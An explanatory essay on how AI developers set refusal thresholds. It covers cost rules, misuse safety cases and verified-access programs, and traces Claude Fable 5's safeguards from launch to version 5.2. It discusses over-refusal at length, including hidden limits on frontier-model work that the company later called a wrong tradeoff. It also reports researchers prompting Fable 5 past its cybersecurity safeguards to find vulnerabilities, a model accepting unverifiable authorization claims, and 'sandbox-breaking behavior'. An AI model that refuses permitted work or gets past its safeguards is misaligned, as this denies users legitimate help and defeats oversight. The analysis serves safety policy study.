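Another reply is that newer models can exceed public sources. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The company based this on its own assessments, which outsiders can't fully check. Its testing of Mythos 5.1 only partly supports the claim. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology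 was 2, for specific help that saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it a 0. Testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas, so most of its value probably lies in assembling and tailoring existing knowledge.

An AI can increase harm by making something people can already do more convenient. Tools for making fake nude images existed long before Grok could make them. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days because it was easy to use and already part of a large social network. Most of its users could have used other tools, but they seem unlikely to have made nearly as many images that way.

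The argument also fails when every company relies on it. Suppose five companies' models can each give an answer that raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Each company can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, because the other four would answer. If all five reason this way, attackers get the full increase of 2 percentage points. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers both the total risk from its models and the extra risk given that other models exist, which Zvi notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A developer needs both figures because the extra risk can be zero for every company while the total is large.

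### From the effort of a bypass to a yearly risk

A miss rate doesn't show how much work a determined attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, measure that work in time and convert it into an estimate of expected harm per year. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for a hypothetical AI assistant and concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks attempting a large-scale attack. The method has five steps:

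1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask.
2. A paid red team tries to get answers to them. The developer records how long each tester takes to get each additional answer.
3. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate team measures, and fits a smooth curve to the results.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without the AI and with an unprotected version of it.
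5. The developer adds the time spent on evasion to the time an attacker needs with the unprotected AI, calculates the yearly risk, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI.

The risk in each situation is

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers attackers with different amounts of patience. Suppose ten people try each year, eight give up after 10 weeks and two after 40, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Suppose also that the safeguards double the time needed, so 40 weeks of effort achieve what 20 would without them.

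| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance after 40 weeks | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 0.1% | 2 |
| AI without safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 28 |
| AI with safeguards | 0 | 0.3% | 6 |

In this example, the AI adds 26 expected deaths a year without safeguards and 4 with them. The safeguards never stop a patient attacker completely, but they save lives because they slow attackers down and most give up. The method can therefore measure the benefit of delay, which a count of missed requests can't.

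Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they think a developer can choose figures cautious enough to compensate:

- Nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes.
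- Attackers send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
- Attackers need a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed looks doubtful, since an AI that made attacks much easier would probably tempt more people to try. Attempts also stop being independent when attackers share a bypass, so the developer in the example keeps testing after release and commits to fixing any dangerous weakness within a month. In one simulation, where a bypass suddenly defeated all the safeguards, the yearly risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to finish their work. A month would be far too long for harms that take only a few requests, such as the millions of images Grok's users made in nine days.

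Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The red team can measure how long evasion takes, but experts still have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success. These are largely the same numbers that were unmeasured in the weapon case. Cautious guesses make developers less likely to underestimate the risk, but can also lead them to restrict a model more than necessary, which hurts legitimate users.

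The laboratory trial gives some idea of how wrong such guesses can be. In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Their forecasts were nearly twice the actual rate without AI and about five times the actual rate with it, and the 15-point advantage they expected from AI did not appear.

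## Where should the line between answering and refusing be set?

A developer can't set a refusal threshold without assuming something about the harm a missed request does, even if it can't measure that harm. Lowering the threshold prevents some misses and adds some false refusals, so any setting implies a view of how much worse a miss is than a false refusal.

### The cost rule

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. If the system answers, it makes a miss with probability p. If it refuses, it makes a false refusal with probability 1 − p. Call the average cost of each mistake C_miss and C_refusal. Then

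expected cost of answering = p × C_miss

expected cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C_refusal

Refusing is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_refusal. Rearranging gives the rule:

refuse when p > C_refusal ÷ (C_refusal + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the developer doesn't have to express either in dollars.

| One miss is as bad as | Refuse when the chance of harm exceeds |
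|---|---|
| 1 false refusal | 1 in 2 |
| 10 false refusals | 1 in 11 |
| 10,000 false refusals | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million false refusals | about 1 in 1 million |

The system in the worked example has a precision of 1.9%, or about 50 false refusals for every harmful request it catches. If missing a harmful request does 10,000 times as much harm as a false refusal, the system prevents far more harm than it causes. If a miss does only 10 times as much harm, the system causes more harm than it prevents, and the developer would do better to refuse nothing. The same low precision may therefore be quite acceptable in a filter for nerve agents but a fault in a filter for rude jokes.

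Precision is an average over all refusals, but the rule applies to each request. Suppose that 100,000 of the day's 509,895 refusals contain 9,890 of the harmful requests, and the other 409,895 contain only 10. In the larger group, about 1 request in 41,000 is harmful, which is below the line of 1 in 10,000. The developer should answer all the requests in that group, even though its refusals as a whole easily pass the test.

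The dollar figures assumed earlier for scams and weapons lead to very different lines. They work out at about $1 of expected harm per missed scam request and $1 million per missed weapon request. If a false refusal costs $1, the system should refuse a scam request when it is more likely than not to be harmful, and a weapon request when the chance of harm is above 1 in a million. Although the rule is exact, the harm estimate it uses is mostly judgment. Multiplying or dividing all three guessed weapon factors by ten would move the line for weapon requests to 1 in a billion or 1 in 1,000.

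The two kinds of error also harm different people. A customer who gets a false refusal may cancel a subscription, whereas the victims of an attack are usually strangers to the company. A developer that counted only its own losses would refuse too little, unless courts, regulators or bad publicity also made it lose money when it answered harmful requests.

### Moving along the curve, and moving the curve

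Each threshold a developer could choose gives a recall and a false-refusal rate. Plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The table shows five points on an invented curve that passes through the worked example, with 10,000 harmful requests in a billion. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Threshold | Recall | False-refusal rate | Misses a day | False refusals a day | Extra false refusals per extra catch |
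|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse nothing | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 0 | |
| Very high | 60% | 0.0005% | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| High | 90% | 0.005% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 15 |
| Medium | 99% | 0.05% | 100 | 500,000 | 500 |
| Low | 99.9% | 0.5% | 10 | 5 million | 50,000 |

Catching the obvious harmful requests causes few false refusals. The remaining ones look more and more like ordinary requests, so each further catch causes more false refusals. The developer should keep lowering the threshold until the next catch would cause more false refusals than preventing a miss justifies. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, the developer should stop at the medium threshold. If a miss is only as bad as 10, the developer should stop at the very high threshold and accept that 4,000 harmful requests a day get through.

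Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier so that it still catches 99% of harmful requests, but its false-refusal rate drops to 0.0075%. False refusals fall by 85%, from 500,000 a day to 75,000, and misses stay at 100. Raising the old classifier's threshold could have cut false refusals by the same amount, but misses would have risen to several hundred a day.

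Users can't tell these two changes apart, because in both cases they see 85% fewer refusals. The developer could also narrow its policy, so that some requests it used to refuse no longer count as harmful. Distinguishing the three requires the miss rate before and after the change, measured under the same policy.

### Imagining everyone who sends the same message

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its models to think and behave. Because Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, Anthropic wants it to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in that context and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic writes that some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. It considers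 other tasks fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the potential harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Where to set the line depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Refusing once one sender in a thousand is malicious implies that helping a malicious user is about a thousand times as bad as turning away a legitimate one. Answering even when most senders are malicious implies that helping a malicious user is the less serious mistake. The exercise counts malicious senders rather than forbidden content because its purpose is to decide what to forbid.

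Suppose 10,000 people ask which common medicines are dangerous to take together, and ten of them want to poison somebody. Refusing would withhold safety advice from 9,990 people to slow down ten who could find the same information in the leaflet that comes with the medicine. Now suppose the same 10,000 people ask how to make a virus spread more easily. The AI should probably refuse in this case, even though the share of people with bad intentions is the same.

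A pharmacist who gets the first question can look at the customer and make a single judgment. A model that treats identical messages alike is setting a policy for all 10,000 people who send them. It could correctly judge any one of them 99.9% likely to be harmless, but it would judge the ten who aren't the same way, so that estimate doesn't settle whether to answer.

The wording of a request can change the group of people Claude should imagine sending it. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks how to reset the password of an online bank account, which Claude should explain. If the person adds that the account is their grandmother's and they want to steal her money, Claude should not help, since few honest people would send that message.

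The exercise works less well for wording that makes a request look better. Suppose 10,000 nurses and 5 malicious users ask about lethal doses and say that they are nurses, so that about 1 sender in 2,000 is malicious. If the assistant answers everyone who claims to be a nurse, other people will learn to make the claim, and the policy will change the population it was designed for. Once 100 malicious users have learned to make it, the malicious share is about 1 in 100. Even if the population is stable, the model has to guess this share, which nobody has measured well, as the earlier estimates of prevalence showed.

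### Answering in part, or with a weaker model

OpenAI's safe completions add a third option to answering and refusing, which is to help as far as the policy allows. In training, each response gets scores for helpfulness and safety, and the reward is the product of the two. A response therefore gets almost no reward if it badly breaks the policy, however helpful it is, or if it is perfectly safe but useless. The model can get a higher reward by giving general information or a safe alternative than by simply refusing. Yuan and colleagues report that this training made the model safer on dual-use prompts and considerably more helpful, and that the unsafe answers it still gave were less severe.

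Anthropic's fallback, another middle option between answering and refusing, uses a less capable model to write the answer rather than limiting the answer's content as OpenAI does.

The same arithmetic covers both. Let h be the share of a miss's harm that the middle option still does when the request is harmful, and u the share of a false refusal's cost that it still imposes when the request is legitimate. Comparing expected costs, as before, gives two lines instead of one:

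use the middle option when p ÷ (1 − p) > u ÷ (1 − h) × (C_refusal ÷ C_miss)

refuse outright when p ÷ (1 − p) > (1 − u) ÷ h × (C_refusal ÷ C_miss)

Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 false refusals, and the middle option leaves a tenth of the harm (h = 0.1) and a fifth of the user's loss (u = 0.2). The system should answer fully when the chance of harm is below about 1 in 45,000, refuse when it is above about 1 in 1,250, and use the middle option in between. The middle option is worth having whenever h + u is less than 1, which is easy to satisfy.

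With this option, the system should stop giving full answers at a much lower threshold, 1 in 45,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, because each mistake does less harm to the user. Anthropic could reasonably make its classifiers more sensitive because it had a fallback, and outside tests of the fallback model on exam questions suggest that users often lose little. But a biologist in the middle of a long analysis may lose nearly all the value of a full answer (u close to 1), and then the argument fails.

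A small h also depends on the weaker model being worse at the specific task. Anthropic says it sends biology requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 because Opus 5 can't give a malicious user as much help. Developers have to remeasure this gap with every release. Opus 5 doesn't pass biology questions to another model, but its successor, Opus 5.5, is capable enough in biology that Anthropic sends its virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5.

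Some false refusals also cost the user money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers stopped before the model had written anything. These were requests flagged for biology, frontier model development, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. An attacker who needs hundreds of tries will notice the bill more than a student who trips the classifier once, so the charge is probably aimed at the right people, but a student flagged by mistake still has to pay it.

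### Claude Fable 5, from launch to version 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the month before, the company doubled the number of staff working on the model's safeguards by moving people from other teams. It still didn't have a biology classifier that could reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. It also set a wide safety margin in cybersecurity. Fallbacks to Opus 4.8 occurred in under 5% of sessions.

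The company defends this choice by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months, while every request went to a weaker model. The launch safeguards made a great many false refusals, but compared with a delay, they gave most users a stronger model and took nothing away from the biologists, who would have had Opus 4.8 either way. Comparing the safeguards with a delay is fair, provided that the margin shrinks once better classifiers are ready.

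One launch safeguard was harder to defend. Fable 5 limited help with developing frontier language models and didn't tell the user. After complaints, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make these safeguards visible, and apologized because it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden false refusal does more harm than a visible one, because the user doesn't know to rephrase the question or ask elsewhere.

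On June 12, three days after launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The directive barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

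According to Anthropic, the government was concerned that there might be a way around the safeguards that restrict Fable 5's use for cybersecurity tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one.

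Anthropic tested other models on the same problems and concluded that the bypass had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In its view, the technique had only reached the safety margin of probably harmless requests. A second purpose of the margin is to have a bypass reach harmless requests before it reaches dangerous ones.

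If Anthropic's tests are right, these misses did very little harm. But the examples don't show how far other people could have taken the technique, which is the more important question about any bypass. A government that sees a safeguard fail three days after launch has some reason to worry about the next failure. That may not have justified withdrawing the model from everyone, but the public accounts don't give the government's full reasoning.

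The government let selected US organizations return to Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also produced more false flags in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

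Under the cost rule, the suspension raised the cost of a miss to the company. A bypass that, according to Anthropic, produced nothing new had taken its best product off the market for nearly three weeks. Any developer that saw this had a reason to lower its threshold for refusing, even if the harm from a miss had not changed.

After the return, Anthropic published the categories into which its cybersecurity classifiers sort requests:

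- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which the classifiers should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which they block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Many of these requests should get through, but the safety margin catches a large fraction.
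- **Benign use**, such as debugging and fixing known flaws, where any block is probably a mistake.

Anthropic's reason for the strictest category is that attackers gain far more from these activities than defenders do, which amounts to claiming that C_miss is large and C_refusal is small. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading antivirus software, so C_refusal isn't zero.

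The company also proposed a scale for grading bypasses from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The grade depends on how much ability the bypass gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A bypass that adds no ability scores 0 regardless of the other factors. A shared scale would make it easier to agree on how serious a bypass is, although a company has an interest in giving its own product's failures low grades. The draft guards against this a little by letting reviewers raise a calculated grade but not lower it.

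On August 7, Anthropic released the retrained biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. That suggests the classifier itself improved and Anthropic didn't just raise the threshold, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. The scope of the 85% is also a little unclear, because the August announcement applies it to biology-related fallbacks, while Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.

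Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. The drop was partly due to a new policy that let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. In June, Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, so much of what counted as a miss then would have counted as a correct answer under the September policy.

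Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the company's early figures, which show about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Multiplying the successive cuts would put cybersecurity blocks at about a sixth of their summer level and biology blocks at about a tenth of their level at launch. These estimates are rough because the company measured the cuts in different ways.

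Anthropic says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1. If so, the classifier improved and the company didn't just loosen the threshold. But its announcements from June to September give results only on particular tests, such as the 99% for Amazon's technique, and no overall miss rate. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports further tests of how well the safeguards cover harmful cybersecurity requests, but tests of that kind have the limits described earlier. The public can therefore follow the fall in blocks over five months quite closely, but has no comparable series for misses.

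### A separate threshold for each group

The export controls applied to everyone because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. A classifier has the same difficulty when somebody asks for exploit code.

Verified access provides information about who is asking that a request alone may lack. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests for exploit code a day, 1,000 of them malicious, and that answering a malicious request is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is then the better choice when the probability that a request is malicious is above about 1 in 10,000.

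| | Requests a day | Malicious | Share | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | refuse |
| Verified professionals | 200,000 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | answer |
| Everyone else | 800,000 | 998 | about 1 in 800 | refuse |

With one rule for everyone, the system should refuse all million requests. Once it can separate the groups, it can answer 199,998 legitimate requests a day while letting through two harmful ones, even though the classifier is no better than before.

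The developer can consider the content of a request as well as which group the user belongs to. A verified user's request starts with a risk of harm ten times below the line, so the system should refuse it only if its content makes harm at least ten times as likely. A request from anyone else starts above the line, so the system should answer it only if its content makes harm about 12 times less likely. Anthropic says it is working on a softer version of this for ordinary accounts, which would consider "account trust signals" without requiring a formal application.

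### The current programs

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations can apply for Mythos through a program for security or one for life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access on the security side, as of December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
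| Typical work | malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | organizations and individuals | organizations | organizations |
| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks | none |

Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details and attest that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review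 every application for Specialized Access.

Every level of verification still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake. By default, they also accept data retention, which lasts 30 days for Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The life sciences program is newer. In August 2026, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models while it set up the program with the US government and enrolled the first participants. The program now gives verified organizations access to Mythos for their own research and development, with safeguards that allow more biology work.

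OpenAI has similar arrangements but publishes fewer details about who gets access. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, after reviewing their biosafety and security controls, among other things. In describing the program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work. For security, it runs Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026, it restricted a specialized model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to the security website AppSec Santa.

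On the same website, a security researcher describes what it was like to go through verification. Claude blocked the researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic's program approved the researcher that afternoon. The requests were as suspicious as before, but Anthropic now knew who was sending them.

### Exclusion and impostors

One objection to verified access is that it excludes too many people who need it. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued in June that a capability "barely moves the needle" for the industry when only 200 organizations have it, roughly the number of partners Anthropic then had for Mythos (quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, 2026). He was praising the public release of Fable 5, which he thought would let defenders work as fast as attackers. But Fable 5 blocked much of the security work he had in mind,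 so his argument also counts against its safeguards.

Anthropic has since opened the program much wider, but access still depends on who is applying. People on the free plan can't apply. An independent penetration tester can get Defense Access but not the level meant for penetration testing. In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might turn an organization down, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. A hospital's security team may therefore be less likely to get approved in one country than in another, for reasons it can't change.

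The cost rule can hide repeated false refusals of the same people. If a tenth of legitimate specialists can't get verified, the total number of false refusals still falls sharply, but the same specialists are left out every day.

The opposite objection is that verification will admit impostors. Suppose the 200,000 verified requests in the example come from 10,000 professionals who send 20 a day each. Answering them all is worthwhile as long as fewer than 1 in 10,000 is malicious, or about 20 a day. Two a day already are, so a single impostor who sends 20 more would raise the total to 22, and answering every request would then do more harm than good.

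That estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a refusal that stops a professional's work does more harm than an average one. If it does ten times as much, the line moves to about 1 in 1,000, and the program can tolerate nine impostors. But the estimate is too optimistic about impostors, who get the strongest model with the fewest safeguards and may do far more damage per answer than a member of the public could.

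Impostors are a realistic threat. Anthropic says that companies copying its models often do so through thousands of fake accounts. An ID check and a selfie should stop most of those, but a well-funded group can register a real company and employ real people. An attacker can also steal a genuine member's login. Anthropic's rules seem designed to guard against theft. Access keys must expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, even the lowest level requires a login method that resists phishing. The model can't be relied on to spot an impostor in conversation either. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify.

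Stricter admission keeps out more impostors but also turns away more honest applicants, so the program has its own trade-off curve. But its reviewers have better evidence than a classifier. They can spend two weeks checking a company's registration, certificates and past work, while a classifier has to decide within seconds from the text alone.

Another way to widen access is to restrict the task instead of the person. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, customers on Claude's Enterprise plan have been able since August to scan their own code for vulnerabilities with Mythos through a product called Claude Security, without joining the verification program. For companies that build security products on Claude, Anthropic accepts applications only if customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. An impostor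 can do much less with such a tool than with a chat window, but so can an honest researcher whose work doesn't fit the tool.
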